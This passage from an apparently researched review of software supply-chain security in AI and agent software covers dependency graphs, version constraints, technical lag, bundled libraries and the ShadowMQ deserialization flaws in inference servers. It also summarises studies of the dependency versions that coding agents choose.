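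The biggest problem with that number is how the researchers handled versions. They assumed the latest version of a dependency when a package did not specify one or the data were missing, and they built the final graph from the latest version of every package. The graph therefore contains Transformers 4.49.0, but CVE-2023-6730 affects only versions before 4.36.0. Using the latest version can make a count too low by missing programs that still run an old, flawed version, or too high by including programs that have not yet installed the version that contains a new flaw.

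A link also doesn't show whether the dependent's constraint accepts a vulnerable version, which makes the count too high. Some links may point to the wrong package, because the study allows links between PyPI and npm. OpenAI publishes a package called `openai` in both registries, so the total of 1,891 may combine the dependents of two separate packages.

The 1,336 figure is best understood as a count of surveyed packages whose maintainers had reason to check their version of Transformers. Probably far fewer packages installed a flawed version, and even fewer had a path to the flawed code. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this last point, citing the Java study by Mir and colleagues.

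### The same pattern in npm and RubyGems

Researchers found a similar concentration in general registries well before agents became popular. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) studied 748,026 npm packages and 94,671 packages from RubyGems, the Ruby registry. The researchers worked out which versions a resolver would have installed on 12 January 2020, so their counts avoid the main weakness of the AI survey.

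A vulnerable npm package exposed a median of 21 other packages, but the worst one exposed 213,851. In RubyGems, the median was 19 and the maximum was 22,233. Sixty percent of vulnerable npm packages had no dependents, and 50 packages accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities found in npm dependencies.

About 16% of the npm packages had a vulnerable direct dependency, and 36.5% had a vulnerable indirect one. Finished programs were exposed more often than packages. Among 13,930 popular GitHub projects that used npm, 79% had at least one vulnerable dependency, compared with 42% of npm packages. A program includes everything its libraries depend on, and so does an agent built from a framework, a gateway and several tool libraries.

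More recent npm data also show that a few flaws cause much of the exposure. *Original Sin of npm* examined about 1.08 million packages from a list made in September 2023 and found known vulnerabilities in the dependency networks of 21.6% of them. It counted 2.15 million cases of a vulnerability in a package's network, and 23 vulnerabilities accounted for half of those cases.

The fall from 42% in 2020 to 21.6% overstates any improvement, because the two studies chose their packages differently. Zerouali and colleagues included only packages with dependencies, whereas 39% of the packages in the newer study had none. Among the newer study's packages that had dependencies, about a third were exposed. The remaining difference may not be a real improvement, because the studies also used different vulnerability databases.

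Although a few flaws account for many of the cases, fixing them everywhere would still leave most affected packages with at least one known vulnerability. According to *Original Sin of npm*, eliminating the 20 most common vulnerabilities would remove 47% of all cases but clear only 16% of the affected packages. Clearing about three-quarters of the packages would require eliminating the 200 most common.

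General registries also have longer dependency chains than the AI survey suggests. The longest path in that survey had six steps, while Zerouali and colleagues found an npm package exposed to a flaw 16 steps away. In *Original Sin of npm*, the dependency networks of packages affected by the most common flaw were largest at levels four to six. The AI survey's chains are probably short partly because it left out so many ordinary packages.

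### The agent graph in 2026

The April 2025 survey contained very little agent software, with 396 packages in its orchestration framework category and only one in its agent category. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much smaller study, fills part of this gap. It maps the dependencies of 51 Python agent frameworks, using both their declared dependencies and the packages their code imports. It also includes figures on the frameworks' popularity, collected in April 2026.

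The researchers found 54 links between frameworks. Fourteen frameworks used LangChain, ten used LlamaIndex, and 18 of the 51 had no links to any other. Frameworks use their competitors' code partly so that developers can combine tools from several of them. Agno, for example, had links to six others. A developer who chose a different framework may therefore still run LangChain code. However, 40 of the 54 links were imports that the framework didn't declare, so installing the framework doesn't automatically install the one it imports.

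Some dependencies run both ways. LangGraph depends on LangChain's core package, and LangChain's code imports LangGraph, so a flaw in either could affect the other.

The largest hub was `pydantic`, a library that checks whether data has the expected format, which 38 of the 51 frameworks required. The next largest were `openai`, which 24 frameworks required, `requests`, which fetches data over the web (23), and `pyyaml`, which reads configuration files (22). None of the four is an agent framework, and all except `openai` are ordinary Python libraries that are just as useful in software unrelated to AI. A serious flaw in `pydantic` could reach nearly three times as many of these frameworks as one in LangChain.

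*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) found a similar reliance on ordinary software across the wider AI stack. It examined 48 open-source projects that together cover the work from collecting training data to running a finished model. The projects declared 4,664 dependencies, and including indirect ones brought the total to 11,508 packages. Most of the indirect dependencies came from shared infrastructure, such as tools for packaging and monitoring software. The true total is higher, because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for projects written in C and C++.

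Many of the 48 projects' dependencies seem to lead to the same packages. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites Arafat's 2025 study of ten registries, in which one declared dependency brought in a median of 8 to 10 indirect ones. At that rate, 4,664 dependencies with nothing in common would bring in roughly 40,000 packages, far more than the actual total, though the comparison is rough.

The graph has a few hubs and a great many packages that nobody reuses, which is normal for any registry. Some of the hubs, such as `openai`, `transformers` and LangChain, are specific to AI, as are the many links between competing frameworks. A team that monitors only its AI packages for new advisories would miss some of the hubs with the greatest reach.

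A package can also have many advisories but few dependents. PraisonAI accounted for more than a third of the AI advisories in Costa's count, but Huang and colleagues report that GitHub listed only two repositories that depend on it, compared with 279,700 for LangChain. GitHub's list is incomplete for newer packages, but a search of public dependency files also found a large gap, with 137 mentions of PraisonAI and about 32,000 of LangChain. A single flaw in LangChain could therefore affect far more programs than all of PraisonAI's flaws combined.

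## How long vulnerable versions stay in use: version constraints and technical lag

A dependency graph shows which packages a flaw could reach, but a package installs a flawed version only if its version constraints allow it. How long that version stays in use depends on when someone finds the flaw, when a fix comes out, and how quickly each package on the dependency path adopts the fix.

### When constraints let a flaw in

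Let A be the set of versions of a package that all the constraints on it together allow, and V the set of versions known to be vulnerable. *PyPitfall* compares these sets to define two kinds of exposure. (It calls the first set S, but S is already a package in the example graph.)

```
guaranteed exposure:   A ⊆ V                     every allowed version is vulnerable
potential exposure:    A ∩ V ≠ ∅  and  A ⊄ V     some allowed versions are vulnerable,

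others are not
```

Suppose the registry has five versions of S, numbered 1.2 to 1.6. Those below 1.5 are flawed, so V is {1.2, 1.3, 1.4}. The exposure of the shop's application then depends on what the framework, the gateway and the tool library accept:

| Constraints on S | Allowed versions (A) | Exposure | A fresh installation gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three accept `S>=1.2` | 1.2 to 1.6 | Potential | 1.6 (safe) |
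| Tool library pins `S==1.4`, the others accept `S>=1.2` | 1.4 | Guaranteed | 1.4 (flawed) |
| Tool library accepts `S<1.5`, the others accept `S>=1.2` | 1.2 to 1.4 | Guaranteed | 1.4 (flawed) |
| Framework requires `S>=1.5`, the others accept `S>=1.2` | 1.5 and 1.6 | None | 1.6 (safe) |
| Framework requires `S>=1.5`, tool library pins `S==1.4` | None | None | An error message |

An upper limit such as `S<1.5` allows updates below 1.5 but can still guarantee exposure, just as a pin does. Developers often add such limits because they expect a later version to break their code.

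Raising the lower limit to `S>=1.5`, as the framework does in the last two rows, rules out every flawed version. If the tool library still pins 1.4, the installation fails, which is inconvenient but alerts the developer to the conflict.

### Exposure across PyPI

*PyPitfall* found 4,655 PyPI packages that forced the use of a vulnerable version (guaranteed exposure) and 141,044 that only allowed one (potential exposure). Both counts are based on 67 vulnerabilities that the researchers selected by hand. The guaranteed exposures were on average 4.1 levels down the dependency tree, so a developer who installs one of these packages has probably never seen the constraint that forces the vulnerable version.

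The larger number is a poor guide to what a fresh installation would contain, because pip prefers the newest allowed version, which usually includes the fix. One library, `urllib3`, which fetches data over the web, accounts for 100,213 of the 141,044 potential exposures. All five `urllib3` flaws in the study have fixes, so most of those packages would get a safe copy if someone installed them today on a clean machine.

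Potential exposure matters more on machines that already have older software. pip normally keeps an installed version if it satisfies the constraints, so a developer can install ten new packages that all accept the fixed `urllib3` and still be running the vulnerable version.

The researchers also simplified the matching, which affects both counts. Their definitions combine the constraints from every path, but their program checked one parent package at a time. If the framework requires `S>=1.5` and the gateway accepts `S>=1.2`, the program would report a potential exposure through the gateway, even though the framework's constraint already excludes every flawed version.

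The shortcut can also miss cases where every allowed version is vulnerable. If only versions 1.3 and 1.4 of S were vulnerable, the constraints `S>=1.3` and `S<1.5` would each allow at least one safe version, but together they would allow none.

The study covers only 67 vulnerabilities, a small fraction of those known in Python packages. It also leaves out 237,693 packages whose dependencies the researchers could not resolve, in some cases only because the package needed a newer version of Python than they were using.

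### Exposure in language-model projects

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (August 2025) similarly checked 52 open-source language-model projects. Of these, 33 had a file listing their dependencies, and 25 of those 33 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. The code for StarCoder, a model that writes software, pinned `transformers==4.28.1`, which has known vulnerabilities. Across all projects, 18 of the 22 constraints on Transformers allowed a vulnerable version.

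The researchers found that 19.8% of strict constraints (exact pins) and 28.5% of loose ones (ranges) were affected, and concluded that loose constraints increase the risk. The comparison doesn't support this, because they counted a range as affected if it included any vulnerable version. An affected pin always installs a vulnerable version, while most affected ranges would probably install a fixed one today, so the strict constraints may well have put more vulnerable code into use.

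### Three measures of technical lag

Exposure describes a single moment. To follow a program over time, researchers measure its technical lag. Let u be the version of a dependency in use at time t, and M the set of newer stable versions available by then:

```
time lag           =  t − release date of the oldest version in M   (0 if M is empty)

version lag        =  number of versions in M

vulnerability lag  =  known vulnerabilities in u
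                      − known vulnerabilities in the newest version
```

Suppose S 1.5 came out on 4 February 2026 and S 1.6 on 1 April. On 15 April, an application that still uses S 1.4 has a time lag of 70 days, a version lag of 2 and, if 1.6 has no known flaws, a vulnerability lag of 1. If the developer moves to 1.5 that day, the time lag falls to 14 days, the version lag to 1 and the vulnerability lag to zero, because 1.5 fixes the flaw.

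Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018), in *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network*, measured time lag for about 120,000 npm packages up to November 2017. They assumed that each dependency was installed at the newest version its constraint allowed, so their figures leave out any further delay from lock files. At a typical point in that period, 24% of dependencies lagged, and 40% of package releases had at least one lagging dependency. From 2015 on, releases with any lag were seven to nine months behind on average, and a quarter of these were more than nine months behind.

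These figures are old and were probably too low even then, because Decan and colleagues excluded packages with no update in 2017. The lag of such packages grows from year to year.

Npm's version constraints explain part of the lag. The constraint `~1.4.0` accepts only bug-fix releases such as 1.4.1, while `^1.4.0` also accepts 1.5. If the maintainer of S publishes a fix only as version 1.5, every dependent that uses `~1.4.0` keeps the flaw until someone edits the constraint. If the maintainer also published the fix as 1.4.1, it would reach those dependents automatically. LangChain did something similar in December 2025, when it fixed its older and newer release series at the same time.

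Version lag is hard to compare between packages because some are released far more often than others. LlamaIndex released more than 140 versions in 2024, according to *When Agents Fail* (2026). A program ten days behind would have missed about four of them, but normally none from a library with two releases a year.

*Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (Panter and Eisty, 2026) reviews 18 studies of lag. Ten measured time lag and six measured version lag, but only a few looked at vulnerabilities. The review also points out that the usual measures can't distinguish neglect from deliberate caution. A team that waits a week before adopting each new release, in case it is malicious, has the same time lag as a team that forgot to update for a week.

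Container images can add further delay. Developers often build an image on a parent image, and one study in the review found that nearly 70% of popular images built this way had an outdated parent, with a median lag of 5.6 months. An agent published as a container can therefore include an old library even if its own constraints are up to date.

### From the first flawed version to the last update

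The total time that an application runs flawed code is the sum of several delays, and different people control each one:

```
total  =  (disclosure − first flawed version)
        + (fix − disclosure)
        + (each intermediate package's release − the release it was waiting for)
        + (application's update − last intermediate release)
```

To see how these add up, suppose the shop's tool library now gets S through another package, a document reader. The reader pins S 1.4, and the tool library pins one version of the reader.

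| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | S 1.2, the first flawed version, comes out | |
| 10 January 2026 | An advisory makes the flaw public | 1,411 |
| 4 February 2026 | S 1.5 fixes the flaw | 25 |
| 6 March 2026 | The document reader releases a version that uses S 1.5 | 30 |
| 20 April 2026 | The tool library releases a version that uses the new reader | 45 |
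| 30 April 2026 | The shop updates its tool library | 10 |

The application was vulnerable for 1,521 days, and the flaw was public for the last 110 of them. The shop's own developer was responsible for only ten days. The delays of the two intermediate packages add up because the tool library can't adopt a new reader before it exists. If both packages had accepted newer versions, the shop could have had the fix on 4 February just by reinstalling.

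A fix sometimes comes out before the advisory, which makes the second term negative. If S 1.5 had appeared on 1 December 2025 and everyone had taken just as long to adopt it, the shop would have had the fix on 24 February, and public exposure would have fallen from 110 days to 45.

### How long flaws stay unknown

In the study of 52 language-model projects, the researchers collected 890 vulnerabilities in the packages the projects used. The median time from the first affected version to disclosure was 56.2 months. The researchers compared this with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages and suggested that packages used for language models get less scrutiny.

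That explanation is doubtful because a few packages dominate the data. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, accounted for 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021. TensorFlow, Django (a web framework) and Ansible (a tool for managing servers) together accounted for 71% of all 890 vulnerabilities, so the median largely reflects the history of these three packages. None of them is obscure, and Django and Ansible are not AI software.

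Advisories may also make flaws look older than they are. The researchers dated each flaw from the earliest version its record listed as affected. If an advisory lists every version before the fix because nobody checked which one introduced the flaw, the flaw appears as old as the package.

Still, other data support the view that flaws usually go unnoticed for years. *Original Sin of npm* found that an average of about four years and eleven months passed between the first vulnerable version and the fix.

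### How long a fix takes to appear

By the time a flaw is made public, a fix is usually available. In the language-model study, maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure. They fixed another 28% a median of 25 days after disclosure (15 for critical flaws) and never fixed the other 3.1%. *Original Sin of npm* reports that flaws were published about 19 days after they were fixed.

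Java shows a similar pattern. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 vulnerabilities in Maven packages. Of those with complete dates, about 82% had a fixed version available before they were entered in the US National Vulnerability Database. For the rest, users waited between a few days and more than four months for a fix. Maintainers did not release fixes noticeably faster for high-severity flaws than for medium-severity ones.

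Releasing a fix early does not help much if users do not know that it fixes a vulnerability. Maintainers often keep quiet about a security fix until the advisory is out, to avoid alerting attackers. Until then, users see an ordinary new version and have no particular reason to install it.

### How long dependents take to adopt it

The language-model study also measured how long projects took to update a dependency after a fixed version came out. The median was 11 days and the longest was 502, but these figures cover only the 9 of 52 projects in which the researchers found security-related pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Among those 9, the most popular had by far the most such pull requests, so the median mainly reflects a few well-staffed projects.

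Hasan and colleagues found 1,677 cases in which a Java project had adopted a fixed version, and 41.7% of these had no linked pull request or issue. In a sample of those that had one, updates proposed by a bot arrived a median of 9 days after the fix, compared with 89 days for updates proposed by a developer. A study of pull requests may therefore miss many updates and overrepresent the fast ones.

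The other problem is that only 7% of the sampled proposals mentioned the vulnerability. The language-model researchers searched for words such as "security" and "CVE", so they would have missed most updates of this kind. More than nine of the 52 projects may have installed fixes, perhaps without knowing it.

These projects also differ from agents. They contain code for training and running models, and their repositories date from 2021 on average, before the current agent frameworks existed. Some may be research code that people read but seldom install. A support agent runs all day and handles messages from strangers, so its operator has more reason to update it.

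Hasan and colleagues' own results are less encouraging, with 85.3% of the 1,677 adoptions coming after disclosure and half of those more than 88 days after it. In the largest group of updates with a pull request, someone proposed the change a median of 105 days after disclosure, and the project accepted it the same day it was proposed.

Automation can shorten that wait. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, can propose security updates once an advisory is out and version updates for every new release.

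| Dependabot when the project adopted the fix | Cases | Median days from fixed release to adoption | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 993 | 110.6 | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 | 31.0% |

Version updates have an advantage because most fixes come out before the advisory. But teams that turn them on are probably more careful about maintenance, so the setting may not explain the whole difference. Nearly a third of these cases still took more than 90 days, because someone has to accept the proposed change. Version updates would also propose a malicious release as promptly as a fix.

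The true delays are probably longer than the table shows, because every median leaves out projects that never updated. Hasan and colleagues identified 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable version, but could determine when the project adopted a fix in only 3.8% of them.

Many developers put off updates because they fear breaking something, but a small experiment suggests that they could often update safely. *Towards Compatibly Mitigating Technical Lag in Maven Projects* (Lu, 2025) describes a tool that picks, for each dependency, the newest version whose changes don't affect the parts a project uses. On 182 Java modules, the tool removed about 80% of the measured lag, and tests failed in five modules. Dependabot removed about 7%, and tests failed in six. The modules came from only five repositories, and passing tests don't prove that nothing broke.

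### Lag in agent frameworks

Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of technical lag in agent frameworks or the programs built on them, but several studies of bugs in agents suggest that the lag could be large.

Agent frameworks change quickly. According to *SelfHeal* (2026), LangChain had more than 55 new versions in 2024 and more than 45 in 2025. Updates often broke existing agents, and pinning particular library versions was among the most common repairs. Those pins also block later security fixes until someone removes them.

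Conflicts between libraries can also block an update. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) found that 23.53% of the technical obstacles developers faced came directly from version dependencies. LiteLLM and Pydantic often caused trouble for people who combined several frameworks. In *When Agents Fail*, violated version requirements caused 61.88% of the bugs in how agents used other libraries' interfaces.

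A developer in this position may be unable to install the repaired version of Pydantic because one of the frameworks does not allow it yet. The developer then has to wait for that framework's next release, as the shop did in the timeline.

These studies show why agent developers might fall behind, but they don't measure how far. Frequent releases could also reduce the lag, because a project that publishes every week can quickly deliver a fix to users whose version constraints accept new releases. Researchers could measure the lag by tracking the lock files of public agent projects over time and comparing the recorded versions with the dates of known fixes.

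### Versions chosen by coding agents

Agents are also starting to choose dependency versions. A language model that writes a version number without looking it up can only give releases that appeared in its training data, and newer ones may have come out since. A new project can therefore start with a dependency version whose vulnerability is already public. The same happens with agent skills.

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by coding agents and by people, across 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. They checked each new version against the advisories that were public when the author opened the pull request.

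| | Coding agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Had a known vulnerability at the time | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Of these, a safe version was available | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Of these, the fix required a new major version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that removed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |

The agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. The vulnerable versions the agents chose were also harder to fix, because a fix can require moving to a new major version, which often means rewriting code. These vulnerabilities may therefore remain longer.

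Singla and colleagues acknowledge that agents and people may have been doing different tasks, which is a serious weakness in the comparison. The human pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes each, and the agents' averaged fewer than two. Some people were probably doing routine maintenance, which removes old flaws. The difference between 2.46% and 1.64% is less open to this objection than the net totals, but it could still reflect different tasks.

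It is also unclear how often agents make such choices. Singla and colleagues' figures imply about 24,000 added dependencies in 33,596 agent pull requests. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, but found that only 1.3% of the 26,760 it studied added a new dependency. Unless a few pull requests added very many packages each, the two studies must have counted different things.

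In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without an agent's tools. They gave the models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for the version of each library. The models tended to choose popular releases from 9 to 31 months before the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks with version numbers included at least one version with a known vulnerability.

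Most of those vulnerabilities were public before the training data ended, so a lack of newer data can't fully explain the problem. Older version numbers have had more time to appear in tutorials and code, which may make models more likely to suggest them. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them external version information did. The models also tended to name the same risky versions, so a single flaw could end up in many unrelated projects.

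Newer coding agents avoid much of this by looking up versions. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a library without naming one, and ran each task three times. In runs where the agents declared the expected library, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 excluded the library's newest version 29% of the time, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39% of the time.

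The results depended heavily on the registry. Neither agent chose an outdated version in any Python or npm run, mainly because they used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which fetch the newest version. GitHub Actions, a service for running automated jobs, has no such command, and both agents wrote an outdated version there every time. Excluding GitHub Actions, the rates fall to about 10% for Claude and 22% for DeepSeek.

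That is good news for agent software, most of which is written in Python or JavaScript. But the npm result rests on only nine valid runs for Claude and eight for DeepSeek. The tasks also involved very popular packages and mostly new code, while an agent working on an old project may have to follow existing constraints. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, so these percentages can't be compared with those of Singla and colleagues.

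Sharma and colleagues also built a tool, YUL, that checks each version against the registry before the agent can save it. If the version is out of date, YUL blocks the change and supplies the current version number. With YUL, the agents ended up with the newest release in 93% of the affected Claude runs and 96% of the DeepSeek ones. The rule doesn't accommodate teams that prefer to wait a few days before trusting a new release.

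## Flaws that travel in copied code and bundled libraries

A developer can update every declared dependency and still run old, vulnerable code, because some packages contain copies of other projects' software. The copy may be a compiled library that the maintainer took from an operating system, or source code that someone copied from another project. Neither has a version constraint, so the dependency resolver can't replace it.

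### How a system library ends up in a Python package

Many Python packages include code in C or another compiled language. Their maintainers can publish the source for users to compile, or a wheel, which is an archive of Python files and precompiled code. pip normally installs the wheel if there is one.

Compiled code often relies on shared libraries, files of common functions that the operating system supplies to many programs. One is libxml2, which reads XML files. The person building a wheel can't know which version of libxml2, if any, a user's machine has. Python's manylinux rules for portable Linux wheels therefore let a wheel rely on only a limited set of system libraries. The maintainer has to put any others inside the wheel, which is called vendoring.

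Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, trace how this happens in igraph, a package for analyzing networks:

1. An automated job starts a manylinux container, a small Linux system for building wheels, and installs Red Hat's libxml2 package in it.
2. The job compiles igraph's own C code, which calls functions in libxml2.
3. A tool called auditwheel works out which shared libraries the compiled code needs and copies libxml2 into the wheel.
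4. auditwheel edits the compiled files' metadata so that igraph loads the bundled copy.

Suppose a user installs igraph with pip on a Debian machine that already has libxml2. The machine now has two copies of libxml2, because igraph's wheel includes its own. When Debian releases a security fix, the system update replaces only Debian's copy, because pip installed the other one. Updating igraph helps only if its maintainer has built a new wheel with a repaired library. Until then, an application with the newest igraph has no technical lag by any of the usual measures, however old its bundled libxml2 is.

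PEP 513, which set out the manylinux rules, warns that projects "assume responsibility for prompt updates" when they bundle a library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts network traffic.

Few projects bundle third-party libraries themselves, but many depend on projects that do. Among the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages, Alexopoulos and colleagues found 1,878 (about 2%) that bundled third-party shared libraries. Through dependencies, these packages affect 28% of PyPI. That figure measures how widely bundled libraries spread, and most of those libraries may have no known flaw.

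### Identifying a bundled copy

A scanner needs a bundled library's exact origin to determine whether the library is vulnerable. The version number alone can mislead because operating-system maintainers often backport security fixes, adding them to an old version instead of moving to a new one. For example, by the eleventh revision of Debian 9's OpenSSL package, Debian had added fixes for 25 CVEs, but the original project's version number was still 1.1.0l. A scanner that looks up only that number will report flaws that Debian has already fixed.

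Alexopoulos and colleagues built PyXSieve, a tool with two methods for identifying copied libraries. One method works for libraries that came from operating-system packages. Because auditwheel changes the metadata of these libraries but not their program code or fixed data, PyXSieve hashes the unchanged parts and looks up the hash in a database of libraries from past Linux packages. For igraph, this identified the exact Red Hat revision of libxml2.

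If nothing matches, PyXSieve assumes that the maintainer compiled the library from the original project's source, and runs a small program to get the version from the library itself. For the image library libpng, the program loads the library and calls the function that returns its version. Searching the file for text that looks like a version number would be unreliable, because libpng also contains the version number of zlib, a compression library. A language model wrote most of these programs, and the researchers accepted each one only if it returned the correct version for copies whose version they already knew.

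PyXSieve identified 94.9% of the copies of libraries with at least one CVE. The researchers checked 97 of the copies without a hash match by hand, and PyXSieve was right about all of them.

They then compared PyXSieve with four other tools on 217 library files. At least two-thirds of the other tools' vulnerability reports were false, while PyXSieve made no false reports and missed four real flaws. The comparison probably overstates PyXSieve's advantage, because the researchers used its own hash matching to establish the correct answer for 188 of the files. Those 188 also came from operating-system packages, where backported fixes cause false reports. Only about half of all bundled copies come from such packages.

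### From bundled flaws to reachable ones

In a larger test of how much backporting matters, the researchers picked one CVE in each of ten commonly bundled libraries and examined the latest wheels of the packages that bundled those libraries. They also built call graphs from each package's Python code into the compiled library to see whether the package could reach the flawed function.

| Library | Packages that bundle it | Flawed, judging by the original project's version | Flawed, judging by exact origin | Can reach the flaw |
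|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 241 | 179 | 102 | 6 |
| libxml2 | 50 | 45 | 28 | 6 |
| FFmpeg | 53 | 18 | 17 | 3 |
| curl | 67 | 37 | 8 | 0 |
| FreeType | 64 | 54 | 34 | 3 |
| HDF5 | 61 | 47 | 47 | 15 |
| PCRE2 | 70 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| ICU | 57 | 34 | 10 | 2 |
| LZ4 | 62 | 50 | 18 | 1 |
| SQLite | 31 | 13 | 7 | 2 |

Across all rows, checking version numbers alone would flag 538 cases, about half of them (265) falsely. The error rate varies greatly between libraries. Nearly all the flagged PCRE2 cases already had a backported fix, while none of the HDF5 cases did.

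The last column adds up to 39 packages, with more than 47 million downloads a month. One of them, pymssql, which connects Python programs to Microsoft's SQL Server database, accounts for over 35 million. For each of the 39, the researchers wrote a short program that triggered the flawed function by calling the package's public functions. This proves the flawed code is reachable, though an attacker may still need to control a particular input. Maintainers have fixed 26 of the 39.

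For each CVE, the researchers then generally took the most popular package that bundled the flawed library and could reach the flaw, and searched for other packages that pinned a vulnerable version of that package. They found 3,831 such dependents, of which 312 (8%) could reach the flaw from their own Python code.

That average depends heavily on Pillow, an image-processing package with 3,424 of the vulnerable pins. Only 104 of those dependents, about 3%, could reach the flaw. The flaw is in a function that loads the shape of a letter in the font library FreeType, and most programs that use Pillow probably never draw text with it. Of the other 407 dependents, 208, or about half, could reach the flaw in their bundled library. A security team whose program only resizes photos could reasonably give the Pillow flaw low priority, but shouldn't assume that flaws in bundled libraries are usually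 unreachable.

The true number of affected packages is probably well above 312. The study covered ten CVEs, followed the dependents of only one package for each, and left out dependents that accept a range of versions but still have an old one installed. Call graphs can miss real paths or include ones that no program would follow.

### Why rebuilding may not be enough

A package's maintainer has to build and publish a new wheel to repair a bundled library, even if the package's own code hasn't changed. One maintainer who received a report from Alexopoulos and colleagues called it a "good wake-up call that wheels need to be recreated more regularly".

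A new wheel can still contain the old flaw. The manylinux2014 container uses CentOS 7, a version of Linux that stopped receiving security fixes in June 2024, so wheels built in it since then include unpatched libraries. Maintainers can move to manylinux_2_28, whose base system is supported until 2029.

Pinning the build tool causes a similar problem. Many projects build with cibuildwheel, and each version of it uses a particular container image. A maintainer who pins the version gets the same image every time, with the same aging libraries. Running a system update at the start of each build solves this, but then two builds of the same source may produce different wheels.

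Maintainers who compile a library from source don't get an operating system's backported fixes. They have to follow that library's advisories themselves or switch to a packaged copy. Since September 2025, auditwheel has been able to list the libraries it copies from operating-system packages, but the list omits those built from source.

### ShadowMQ

Pasted source code is harder still to trace, because it becomes part of the new project's own files. The best-known recent case in AI software involves inference servers, several of which send messages between their own processes or machines with ZeroMQ, a messaging library available in Python through the `pyzmq` package. Its `recv_pyobj()` function receives a message and immediately rebuilds it with pickle, so anyone who can send a message to that connection can run code on the server.

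The security company Oligo found this pattern in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fixed version on 10 October, according to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | Flaw made public | Affected versions | Repair |
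|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | 23 October 2024 | Before 0.0.41 | JSON replaced pickle |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | 29 April 2025 | Before 0.18.2 | The server checks that each message comes from a holder of a secret key |
| vLLM | 6 May 2025 | 0.5.2 and later, with the older V0 engine | None at first; the advisory now lists 0.10.0 |
| MAX Serve (Modular) | CVE published 18 November 2025 | Before 25.6, with an experimental feature on | The safer format msgpack replaced pickle in June 2025 |
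| SGLang | In Oligo's report; related flaws in March and May 2026 | Varies by flaw | Incomplete at the time of Oligo's report |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | In Oligo's report | Not listed | None at the time of Oligo's report |

The order of disclosure doesn't show who copied from whom. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* gives direct evidence that SGLang copied code, since its vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM". It also states that Modular's server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. But it presents no such evidence for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have independently chosen the same convenient way to send Python objects. Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack, so it has a commercial interest in a dramatic account.

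The official records describe narrower risks for some of these servers. NVIDIA's record, published by GCVE (2025), describes an attack that needs local access to the TensorRT-LLM server. According to *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the Modular flaw affects only servers with one experimental feature turned on.

Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as fixed because a new engine, V1, replaced V0 as the default. NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* reports that the maintainers chose not to fix V0 because a fix would require extensive changes and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still using V0 across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network. An attacker would first have to take over the main machine or redirect its traffic. The advisory from vLLM (2025) now lists 0.10.0 as the patched version, but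 its text still says there will be no fix.

In March 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws, described two more SGLang modules that unpickled messages from unauthenticated senders. Version 0.5.10 fixes both. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 0.5.5 as the first version affected by one of these flaws, which suggests that the developers had repeated the pattern in newer code. CERT Coordination Center's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another instance on 18 May. No patch was available at that date, and the maintainers had not responded.

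Updating `pyzmq` would not have protected any of these servers. Its maintainer told Oligo that `recv_pyobj()` "shouldn't be used except for trusted sources" and added a warning to the documentation. The function does what its author intended, so there is no vulnerable version for a scanner to report. Scanners also match advisories to packages by name, so a vLLM advisory won't make them flag SGLang.

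### Similar flaws without copying

Developers can also make the same mistake independently, because AI projects often solve the same problems. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* describes similar flaws in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two tools for fine-tuning models. In both, a user can enter the location of a model file in a web interface, and the program passes that file to `torch.load` without a safety check. LLaMA-Factory does this through ordinary function calls, while ms-swift builds a command and runs it as a separate program, so a search for copied code would probably miss the connection.

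InfraScope, a research tool, takes a published flaw and uses language models to look for others that work the same way. In a test with eight known flaws and 20 projects, it reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. A maintainer would still have to check each report, but that is far less work than reading the whole project.

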